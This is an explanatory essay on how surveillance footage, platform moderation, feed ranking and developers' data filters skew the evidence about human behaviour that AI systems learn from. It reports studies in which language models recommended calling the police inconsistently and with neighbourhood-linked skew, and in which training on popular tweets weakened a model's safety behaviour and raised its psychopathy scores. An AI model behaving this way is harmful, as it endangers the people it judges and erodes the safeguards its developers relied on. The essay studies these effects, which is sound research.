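$$-\log p(f_t\mid \text{earlier frames}) = \frac{\lVert f_t-\hat f_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

A large error therefore means that the frame was improbable given the earlier ones.

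In a simplified example that leaves out the pixels, a system scores each act by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the act's share of the training footage from the same camera, and flags any score above 5. One camera films a pavement where many people cycle despite a city ban. Another films a cathedral square where people mostly obey the same ban.

| Act | Share on the pavement | Score | Share in the square | Score |
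|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 84.9% | 0.2 | 94.95% | 0.1 |
| Cycling, against the rules | 15% | 1.9 | 0.05% | 7.6 |
| Stopping to sketch a building | 0.1% | 6.9 | 5% | 3.0 |

On the pavement, the system ignores the cyclists and flags the person sketching, and it does the reverse in the square. Whether it flags cycling depends entirely on how many people broke the rule while the camera was collecting training data. More footage from the same pavement would only increase its confidence in classifying cycling there as normal.

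In real systems, alerts depend less closely on frequency than this. A child running past may produce a large prediction error because of the speed of the movement, while a pickpocket who moves smoothly produces a small one. A powerful network may also predict a bicycle's motion well even if it has seen few bicycles. These complications make the alerts less predictable without making them a better guide to what people approve of.

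Researchers' own test data has the same problem. A widely used collection of videos from the University of California, San Diego shows campus walkways. Its training clips contain only pedestrians, and the events that a system should flag include cyclists, skateboarders, small carts and a few people in wheelchairs. This is a reasonable test of whether software can spot something different. But a wheelchair user has broken no rule, and a security guard who received an alert about one would need to know that "abnormal" here only means "absent from the training clips".

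Much of computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images and video, deals with recordings of people. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers published at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The team closely read 100 papers and 100 patents and reported that 90% enable extracting data about humans, although the study's own counts give 88%. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2025 gives 90% for the papers and 86% for the patents. Only two of the 200 documents dealt exclusively with things other than people. Many of the rest involve tracking people during everyday activities such as walking and shopping.

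Kalluri and colleagues found that, among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. This measure is limited because they identified surveillance patents by certain indicator words, and companies never build many of the things they patent. They also did not test what any model learned about behaviour. The finding is relevant because the people who design these systems often intend them for watching others, so the choice of what to record and what to look for is unlikely to be neutral.

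### Turning records into judgements

A developer could try to fix the cycling example by telling the system the rule, so that it only has to detect the facts (a bicycle, on this pavement) and apply the ban. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this procedure reproduces human judgement. The researchers made up four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or short texts and had 20 people judge every item in each of two ways.

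One group answered factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. If a participant found a banned feature in an item, the researchers counted that answer as a judgement that the item broke the rule. The other group read the rule and said whether each item broke it. If applying a rule only required checking facts, the two groups should have agreed.

In all four settings, the factual answers produced more violations on average than the direct judgements. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for 38% of the meals. The gap remained when the factual group knew the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Image and text models that the team trained on the factual answers also flagged more violations than people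 did.

This is evidence that people apply rules more leniently than the literal wording requires, at least when the rules are fictional and the answers have no consequences. A surveillance system that detects facts accurately and applies a rule mechanically could therefore be stricter than the people it monitors. This is the opposite of the error in the pavement case, where the system accepts an offence because it is common.

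*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) provides a test with real footage from home cameras. Ring, which Amazon owns, sells doorbell cameras and runs Neighbors, an app where residents share their recordings. The paper uses 928 videos that residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas posted in 2019. Each lasted under a minute and showed one person. Paid annotators judged that 39% showed a theft or break-in, while the others showed people waiting at the door, leaving or talking to a resident.

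The researchers gave up to ten frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked whether a crime was happening and, in a separate prompt, whether someone should call the police. They ran each prompt three times per video.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Recommended calling the police | 20% | 46% | 44% |
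| Recommended it when annotators saw no crime | 12% | 39% | 43% |

The models almost never answered that a crime was happening but often recommended calling the police. Claude's recommendations were only weakly related to whether the annotators had seen a crime. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question 81% of the time, and more often when the video showed a crime. The table leaves out refusals, so GPT-4's two figures for calling the police, which make it look the most restrained, come from only 257 of the videos.

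Depending on the pair, two models gave different kinds of answer to the police question for 30% to 77% of the videos. These figures overstate how far the models' norms differ, because the researchers counted "yes" and "it depends" as a disagreement. Claude gave an ambiguous answer 44% of the time and Gemini 13%, so some of the disagreement comes from how often each model gave a definite answer.

In a regression analysis, all three models were more likely to recommend calling the police when the video was filmed at night. For Gemini, a visitor who came to the door and left immediately raised the chance about as much as a break-in did. Together, all the features the researchers measured, including the activity, the time of day and the neighbourhood, explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in recommendations.

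Other things being equal, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although they were not given the videos' locations. GPT-4's explanations mentioned delivery workers more often in mostly white areas, while Gemini's used phrases such as "casing the property" more often in other areas. But when the footage showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly white neighbourhoods (65% of the time, compared with 52% elsewhere). The skin tone of the person in the video did not make any of the models significantly more likely to recommend calling the police.

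The study cannot show whether biased training data caused these results, because the researchers had no access to the training data or the models' inner workings. In *AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance* (Zewe, 2024), an MIT News article, Jain says it is hard to tell where the inconsistencies come from. The researchers suspect that the companies restricted what the models may say about crime, which would be an effect of later training rather than of the corpus. They also think residents would call the police less often than Gemini and Claude recommended, but they did not compare the models' answers with people's.

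The videos themselves show more clearly how camera footage can mislead. Residents choose which recordings to post on Neighbors, and they mostly post about crime and safety. The researchers then narrowed the selection further. A model trained on the resulting videos would learn that about two in five people who come to a stranger's door alone are thieves or burglars. Even if every video were accurate, the model would badly misjudge visitors, because residents rarely post recordings of ordinary visits, such as a neighbour returning a borrowed ladder.

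### Do behaviour records correct what people say?

The main argument for training on records of behaviour is that people describe their own behaviour inaccurately, even when they have little reason to lie. Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared people's estimates of their phone and media use with logs from their devices. The correlation was only about 0.38, where 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly with the logs. A model that learned about phone habits from what people write would inherit those errors, while a model trained on the logs would avoid them.

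There is some evidence that models gain from direct records of behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and trained it further on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than the original Llama did. In nearly every experiment, it also beat the specialised models psychologists had built for the task. Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text about people, so the records must have contained something useful that it had not learned from the text.

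Online shopping is closer to everyday life. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could predict what real customers would do next on a shopping site. A large general model got about 12% of the actions right, while a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on real sessions got about 17%. Training on the records helped, but most predictions were still wrong. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since a shopper may leave the site for a reason the records don't show, such as a phone call from a friend.

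Neither comparison measures the effect of monitoring. The participants whose data trained Centaur knew psychologists were recording them, and many of their tasks were gambles or memory tests in which they had little to hide. Lu and colleagues compared models with and without behavioural training, so the smaller model's advantage could come partly from learning how the site works rather than how people behave.

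Direct records would be most useful when they cover conduct that people prefer not to mention. For example, some customers buy a dress, wear it to a party and return it for a refund. Few would admit this in a survey or under their own name online, while a retailer's records include every return. A model trained on those records could learn how often people return dresses after a weekend. But the log entry may be the same whether the customer wore the dress or found it too tight, unless warehouse staff notice and record a sign of wear, such as a wine stain.

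## How do platform moderation and ranking change the behaviour a model sees?

A retailer's database records every returned dress, but moderators may delete a post about returning one, and other users may vote it up or ignore it. Removal lowers $s$ in the earlier formula, the chance that a written account reaches the corpus. Ranking and voting mainly affect $c$, the number of copies, though they also lower $s$ when a developer discards posts that few people liked.

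Much of the research concerns Reddit, a site where people talk in thousands of topic forums called subreddits. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and enforce its rules. Members vote comments up or down, and the votes help decide which comments other people see.

### What moderators remove

*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) draws on more than 2.8 million comments that moderators removed from 100 subreddits. The researchers used a classifier for each subreddit to predict what its moderators would remove, and looked for comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers flagged for removal. From these they identified eight norms that most of Reddit shares. Racist and homophobic abuse, misogynistic slurs and attacks on moderators all break these norms.

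Moderators also removed comments supporting or opposing Donald Trump, depending on the subreddit. The researchers concluded that such comments hurt the discussion and were not necessarily abhorrent to everyone. A removed comment may be an ordinary opinion that was unwelcome in that subreddit, so a model's training data would show more agreement within each subreddit than existed among its visitors. Across Reddit, removals of opposing views partly cancel out.

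All eight norms concern what people say or post. None forbids people from admitting that they shoplifted or lied to a manager, so the norms give little reason to think moderators across Reddit delete such admissions, although some subreddits may.

Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, studied how much rule-breaking remains on 97 of the most popular subreddits. They tuned classifiers to miss almost no violations, accepting many false alarms, and had people check a sample of the flagged comments. They estimated that about 6% of comments in 2016 and 4% in late 2020 broke one of eight norms. Moderators had removed only about one in twenty of the violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in late 2020.

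At those rates, removal hardly changes the share of comments that break a norm. If that share starts at 6.4% and moderators remove a twentieth of the violations and nothing else, it falls to 6.1%. With the 2020 figures, it falls from about 4.4% to 4.0%. The mix of violations changes more, because moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar language.

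Reddit can also ban an entire subreddit, which those percentages leave out. For *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) went back to 100 subreddits that earlier researchers had studied and found that Reddit had banned some of them. A model trained on a crawl made after the bans would have no examples of how people behaved there, even if most of the comments were mild.

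### Before or after the deletion

Researchers can study removed comments only if they save them before they are removed. For the collection that Park and colleagues used, a program saved comments as people posted them and checked 24 hours later which ones Reddit had replaced with a "removed" tag. A developer who collects comments as they appear likewise gets offending text that a crawl of the same page a week later would miss, because the tag would have replaced it.

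When a platform removes a remark, the replies usually stay. A crawl made after the removal may contain five people telling someone off for a remark that is no longer there. The crawl keeps evidence that people disapprove of such remarks (the injunctive norm) but loses evidence that people make them (the descriptive norm).

The losses continue for years. In 2021 researchers published a dataset of abuse on Reddit with 1,394 discussions and 27,487 labels. Hebert, Kopp and Cohen (2026) report in *Community Norms in the Spotlight* that only 183 discussions and 2,765 labels were left by November 2025. They blame platforms' incentive to remove the content that such datasets need, though some users may have deleted their own comments. Abuse is an extreme case, and we shouldn't expect losses this large in threads about ordinary topics such as cooking.

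### Coded spellings

Platforms increasingly rely on automatic moderation, which can be as simple as a list of banned words. Users get round such lists with substitutes such as "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex", much as some of the Weibo users in Chen and colleagues' survey disguised sensitive words.

Coded spellings help posts survive moderation but spread the evidence about a behaviour across different terms. Suppose 100 people each post about taking drugs at a festival, half in plain words and half in code. If moderators delete 40 of the plain posts and none of the coded ones, 60 posts remain. A model that has learned the code can use all 60, while one that hasn't can use only ten. New codes are the hardest to learn because there are few examples of them, and users have a reason to keep inventing more.

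Code words could also mislead a model about what people disapprove of. Someone who types "seggs" may not object to sex or to the word "sex", and may only want to avoid a platform's penalty. A model trained on many such posts could learn that people consider the subject shameful, when only the platform's rules discourage it.

Classifiers are harder to evade than word lists, but they also make odd mistakes. Park and colleagues cite a test of Perspective, a tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. Perspective rated the single word "Arabs" as 63% toxic and "I love fuhrer" as 3%. A platform that relied on such scores would delete harmless mentions of Arabs and leave up praise for Hitler.

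### What votes select

Reddit votes can shape a corpus that contains no Reddit comments. For its 2019 model GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. This produced about eight million documents, and the Pile includes a later remake of the collection. The threshold favours pages that people found interesting or funny, so a report of a brawl at a wedding is more likely to be included than an ordinary wedding announcement.

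Some research corpora apply a score threshold to the comments themselves. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) contains 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits. Part of it covers everyday conduct, with comments from subreddits such as r/confession and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. For that part and the part on US politics, the researchers kept only comments with a score of at least 10. They also drew half of the sample from comments with especially strong moral language, because random sampling found too little of it. That makes sense for a dataset about moral judgement, but a model that learned from it as if it were ordinary conversation would greatly overestimate how much people moralise.

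To study what voters reward, Goyal and colleagues took 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all in the top 5% of scores for their subreddit. They asked GPT-4o to name up to three qualities that had made each comment popular. Humour and being "relatable" were the only qualities that appeared in at least three quarters of the subreddits in both years, and GPT-4o applied the humour label to 42% of the comments. Two people checked a sample and found that 77% of the qualities GPT-4o had named were present.

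People exaggerate when they joke, so a corpus weighted towards funny comments may make everyday mishaps look more dramatic than they are. Relatability could have a more useful effect. If a comment about pretending to have read a colleague's report gets thousands of votes because readers do the same, voting makes common behaviour that few people mention more visible. In the formula, a high $c$ would make up for a low $d$. We can't tell from Goyal and colleagues' counts which effect is larger, because they classified qualities of writing, not the conduct the comments described.

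Upvotes are also a poor guide to politeness. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which comments 15 subreddits would upvote by choosing the least toxic ones, and did no better than chance. A developer who keeps popular comments will get a different sample of the same conversations than one who keeps inoffensive comments.

### What feeds amplify

Most large platforms rank posts by the engagement they are likely to get, such as likes and replies. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment that compared Twitter's ranking with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. Twitter's ranking showed people more emotionally charged tweets and more tweets that expressed hostility towards political opponents. People said these tweets made them feel worse about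 the other side, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose.

William Brady and colleagues repeated the comparison on Bluesky, a smaller platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 2,000 users saw the newest posts first, posts ranked by engagement, or a feed that reduced the influence of the most extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed.

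The experiment also found that people with the engagement feed misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but two accounts from the same university differ on the direction. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports the opposite, that users thought their network was less tolerant than it was. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with both accounts' description of the result as surprising, and with Brady's explanation that people saw toxic posts surrounded by angry replies. If it is right, the same feed made bad behaviour look both more common and less acceptable. A model trained on arguments could learn both things too, because its training text includes the replies along with the offending post.

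A feed can have this effect on a corpus if the developer sets a minimum score for posts, if the crawler finds posts by following what is popular, or if people quote and repost the same text many times. A crawler that downloads every post once collects the ignored ones along with the popular ones. Ranking could also change what people write, since Goyal and colleagues cite earlier findings that users who receive upvotes later post more of what their community likes. On Bluesky, though, the engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted over the eight weeks.

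### A few people write much of the text

Even a complete, unranked crawl gives more weight to people who post more. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes a common finding that a tiny minority of very active users produce most political content while most users only read. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel link such imbalances to pluralistic ignorance, meaning false beliefs about what other people consider normal.

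In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) report that participants guessed, on average, that just over 40% of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment within 18 months. The real figure, from an earlier analysis by Kumar and colleagues, was 3.1%. Participants had not misunderstood the definition, since they were good at identifying the comments that software had classed as toxic.

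The gap depends heavily on the threshold. That analysis counted a comment only if the Perspective tool estimated that at least nine in ten people would find it severely toxic. Lee and colleagues also used looser definitions to recalculate the share of accounts.

| Share of people who would find the comment severely toxic | Accounts with at least one such comment |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 13.9% |
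| 70% | 20.6% |
| 60% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 33.1% |

At the loosest setting, a third of accounts had posted something toxic at least once, which is hard to call a small minority. Participants still overestimated this share, but by 8 percentage points instead of 38.

How much these accounts write matters more for a model. The 3.1% produced a third of all comments, toxic or not, or about 16 times as many per account as everyone else. If a corpus leaves out usernames, a model has no direct way to tell that 500 comments came from one person. It could learn correctly how often toxic comments occur and still greatly overestimate how many people write them.

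Some of this concentration arises because the measure counts an account as "toxic" after a single toxic comment. If every comment had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic, an account with 10 comments would have a 1% chance of at least one, and an account with 1,000 comments would have a 63% chance. Prolific commenters would make up much of the "toxic" group even if they were no ruder than anyone else.

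Popularity can distort people's impressions in a similar way. *The friendship paradox* (2026) describes how well-connected people are over-represented among everyone's contacts. Suppose one person in a group of ten is friends with the other nine, who have no other friends in the group. If only the popular person goes out every night, a tenth of the group does so, but nine of the ten people see all their friends doing it. The same distortion applies to drinking and parties as well as politics. A crawler would repeat the error if it collected posts from the accounts with the most followers, but not if it collected one post from each person.

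### Popular tweets and "brain rot"

The studies so far concern platforms and human readers. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested how popular posts affect a language model. "Brain rot" is slang for the supposed effect on people of too much trivial online content.

The researchers made two training sets from a million public tweets posted from 2021 to 2023. One contained short, popular tweets, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained tweets of more than 100 tokens that had received no reactions. Each set had 1.22 million tokens, so the amount of text could not explain any difference in the results.

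They used these sets for continued pretraining of four models: Meta's Llama 3 8B and three from Alibaba's Qwen family. All four were finished assistants, not base models. Each model trained on its tweets three times, then on 5,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers also mixed the two sets in different proportions to see whether a larger share of popular tweets had a larger effect.

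The tests measured how well the models answered school science questions and found information in long texts, and whether they followed harmful instructions. Another test, TRAIT, is a multiple-choice personality test about what the model would do in particular situations. A higher psychopathy score means the model more often chose answers associated with that trait. All scores below run from 0 to 100 and are for Llama 3 8B. The "before" model was trained on the same 5,000 instructions but no tweets.

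| Test | Before | Control tweets only | 20% popular | 50% popular | 80% popular | 100% popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Risk from following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
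| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |

Reasoning got steadily worse as the share of popular tweets rose, mostly because the model answered without working through the problem first. The personality scores changed less steadily. Training only on the control tweets, which were long and had no likes, raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the total rise. The score was lower with an equal mix of control and popular tweets, then jumped when popular tweets made up 80% of the mix. The control tweets alone made the model less narcissistic than it was before training, and only training entirely on popular tweets made it more narcissistic.

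The large jump in psychopathy also appeared in only one of the four models.

| Model | Psychopathy before | After control tweets | After popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Every model scored higher after training on the popular tweets than after training on the control tweets, which is some evidence for a real effect. But Llama accounts for nearly four fifths of the combined difference, and Qwen3's score fell sharply after training on either set.

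The tweets may have raised Llama's scores by undoing some of its earlier training. Meta had trained it to be a considerate assistant, and Xing and colleagues cite research in which even harmless extra training weakened a model's safety behaviour. If so, part of the rise would come from tendencies that post-training had suppressed, not from a norm the model learned from Twitter. The large effect of the unpopular tweets is consistent with this.

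The control set also exaggerates the effect of ranking, because a feed doesn't replace long, ignored tweets with short, popular ones. Random tweets are a fairer comparison, and the researchers trained Llama on those too. The risk from harmful instructions rose from 61.4 before training to 83.1 with random tweets and 88.8 with popular ones, so random tweets alone produced about four fifths of the increase. Popularity mattered more for reasoning, where random tweets produced only about half of the decline. The paper gives no personality scores for this comparison.

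Another test separated popularity from length and found that, for this model, length affected safety more than popularity did. When the sets differed only in length, short tweets raised the risk from harmful instructions by 28.6 points over long ones. When they differed only in popularity, the gap was 6.4 points. For reasoning, popularity had the larger effect, with a gap of 16.6 points compared with 10 for length.

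Automatic ratings of 5,000 tweets from each set showed more anger, insults and negative feeling in the short, popular ones. This fits with the finding that engagement ranking promotes outrage, and the difference in tone could explain some of the personality scores. Xing and colleagues treat it only as a possible explanation, since they did not vary tone separately.

Even a clear personality result would not show what the model had learned about norms. In TRAIT, the model chooses an action in a scenario, which Xing and colleagues defend as better than asking it to describe itself. But a model could choose to ignore a crying colleague while correctly estimating that most people would help and would disapprove of anyone who didn't. The researchers did not ask the model what people commonly do or approve of.

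To try to repair the damage, the researchers asked Llama to criticise and correct its own reasoning, but this made its errors more frequent. Six rounds of criticism from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, brought the rate of skipped reasoning back to about its original level, but GPT-4o-mini was supplying some of the reasoning.

Further training only partly repaired the model. The researchers increased the instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the popular tweets. In other runs they trained it on up to 2.4 million tokens of cleaned web pages, or on the control tweets. Instruction examples worked best, but the most successful repair still left the model 17.3 points short on the science questions and 9 points short on long texts, with a harmful-instruction risk 17.4 points too high. The instruction examples were general and not safety training, so a company that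 targeted the harmful answers might do better. Xing and colleagues reported no personality scores after the repairs.

The damage also depended on the size of each training step. With steps a tenth as large, the gap between popular and control tweets on the long-text test shrank from about 19 points to 4. A model's original pretraining also mixes tweets with a great deal of other text. Xing and colleagues estimate that social and user-generated sources make up about 17% of the Pile, and tweets are only one kind of such text.

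### Which way the forces push

Removing comments makes people look more polite and more in agreement than they are. On popular subreddits the effect on politeness is small, because moderators miss at least nine violations in ten. Ranking posts by engagement increases the anger and political conflict in feeds, and on Bluesky the increase was tens of per cent. If a developer selects posts by popularity, ranking is therefore likely to distort the training data more than the removal of individual comments does. If the developer includes every post once, the main distortion may come from the most active people writing a disproportionate share of the posts.

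The direction of the skew is less certain for everyday conduct. Users upvote jokes, which may exaggerate, and relatable admissions, which may be truer to life than what people usually say in public.

These studies directly tested only the effect of popularity on models, and that test measured reasoning, safety and personality. None of them compared a model trained on comments saved before moderation with one trained on the comments left afterwards, and none asked a model trained on popular posts how often people are late, lie to their managers or return a worn dress.

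## Whose speech do developers' own data filters remove?

A post that gets past a platform's moderators may still not reach a model, because the developer filters the text again before training. Developers have good reasons to do this, since a raw crawl of the web contains large amounts of pornography, hate speech, computer code and repeated boilerplate such as privacy policies. But filters select text by its words and style, which vary between groups of people and between subjects, so they can lower $s$, the chance that an account of a behaviour survives, more for some behaviours than for others.

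### How the filters work

Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from a single 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They removed any document that contained even one word from a public list of "bad" words, whatever the context. The list, which includes "porn" but also "sex", was originally created to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those kept. This follows from the rule that a single listed word removes a document. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and such words fall at random, a document of $n$ words is kept with probability $0.9999^n$, which is 96% for 400 words and 67% for 4,000.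 A long account of somebody's marriage is therefore more likely to be removed than a short one, even if both are equally inoffensive.

A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles writing that the developer already considers good. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI took Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended as examples of good text, and random web pages as examples of the rest. The classifier then learns a weight $w_i$ for each word or short phrase $i$ and gives a page the score

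$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}},$$

where $x_i$ measures how often the phrase occurs on the page and $b$ is a constant. Phrases that are more typical of the good examples raise the score. The developer then drops low-scoring pages or includes them less often. Nothing in the formula refers to accuracy or honesty, only to resemblance.

To build a toxicity classifier, people label comments as insulting, obscene, threatening and so on, and a model learns to predict their labels. The developer then drops documents that score above a chosen threshold. Jigsaw's Perspective tool gives scores from 0 to 1, and its documentation recommends thresholds anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, so two developers using the same classifier can end up with quite different corpora.

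The three methods also remove very different amounts of text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on Common Crawl samples and counted the mentions of well-known people that each one removed. The ranges below cover men and women of Western and post-colonial origin.

| Filter | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 1.6–4.2% |
| A list of slurs | 0.4–0.9% |
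| Three toxicity classifiers | 0.1–0.9% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 11–17% |
| Quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit | 33–45% |

The quality classifiers removed the most text but were poor at removing harmful text. The classifier based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of those the other filters had flagged, so the flagged share of the corpus rose by about a quarter. This may be because the most common match for the list of slurs was "slave", a word that newspapers and encyclopaedias have good reasons to use.

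### From C4 to "about me" pages

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents that C4's blocklist had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics, and the excluded text included legislative debates about same-sex marriage. The blocklist therefore removes from the training data some evidence of what people approve of (the injunctive norm) as well as of what they do in private (the descriptive norm).

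Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to trigger removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of excluded documents, they classed 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" as inoffensive or non-sexual. The list's users presumably wanted to remove the rest.

The audit's best-known finding is that the blocklist removed an estimated 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The researchers identified dialects with a classifier that others had trained on tweets and on census data about the places the tweets came from.

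Quality classifiers are biased in subtler ways. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier used to filter GPT-3's training data and scored articles from US high-school newspapers, which they matched to data about each school's area. Newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though the difference for each factor was modest. Other things being equal, scores were one percentage point higher where house prices were twice as high, and about seven points lower in a fully rural county than in a fully urban one. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

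Subject and style mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, while those about Christmas and other holidays scored nearly 6 points lower than the food pieces. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by another 5 points. Among essays from an English exam, answers to a question about whether advertisements exaggerate scored almost 70 points higher than answers about whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.

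This probably matters more for learning everyday norms than the differences between schools do. People usually describe their own conduct in the first person, and many of those descriptions concern meals, families and holidays. A developer who relied on these scores would keep more arguments about presidents and fewer accounts of family meals.

School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, but *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The researchers took one other page from each site, ran ten quality and language filters, and checked which groups lost the most pages when a classifier removed the lowest-scoring 10%. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to group, it would remove 10% of every group's pages. The Wikipedia-based classifier removed about 20% of pages from people who called themselves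 "momma" or "mama". The GPT-3-style classifier removed 33% of pages from home inspectors and 16% of pages from a group of sites that were mostly personal blogs.

Yet the same blogs did unusually well under another common method, a set of simple rules about length, repetition and symbols. Those rules removed 19% of the blog pages, compared with 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion. The filters also generally kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, partly because many businesses had short, repetitive pages that listed products. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors. So filters don't uniformly work against personal writing, though a blog that passes the simple rules may still score below a news article when the developer applies a quality classifier.

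Developers of English models also drop pages that software does not recognise as English. One widely used tool was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Sometimes these tools mistook names of products, people or places for another language, and sometimes the page did mix English with Chinese or another language. Either way, the training data loses some of what people in Eastern Asia write about themselves in English.

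### African American Language in twelve corpora

African American Language, the term more recent work prefers, has its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for it in 12 public corpora with the same dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues used. The table shows some of their results.

| Corpus | Share of documents classed as African American Language |
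|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (strictly filtered for educational content) | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered, sample) | 0.18% |

Stricter filtering tends to go with a lower share. The clearest case is FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, whose share is about 30 times lower than FineWeb's. Some of the other differences are less certain. The estimate for RedPajama-v2 has a margin of error of 0.09 points, so its true share could be below Dolma's. The figure for RedPajama also looks too low, because C4 is one of RedPajama's sources, yet the classifier found 280,604 such documents in C4 and only 63,189 in RedPajama.

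Most of C4's shortage of African American Language existed before the blocklist removed anything. About one document in 900 was in African American Language without the blocklist, and about one in 1,300 with it. The earlier shortage may have come from C4's other filters, from which pages Common Crawl had collected, or from speakers writing differently on public websites.

These counts also depend on a classifier that performed badly. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had labelled as African American Language. They found identifiable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those with a probability of at least 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. The true shares could therefore be less than half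 of those in the table. They could also be higher if the classifier missed many genuine examples, which this check did not measure.

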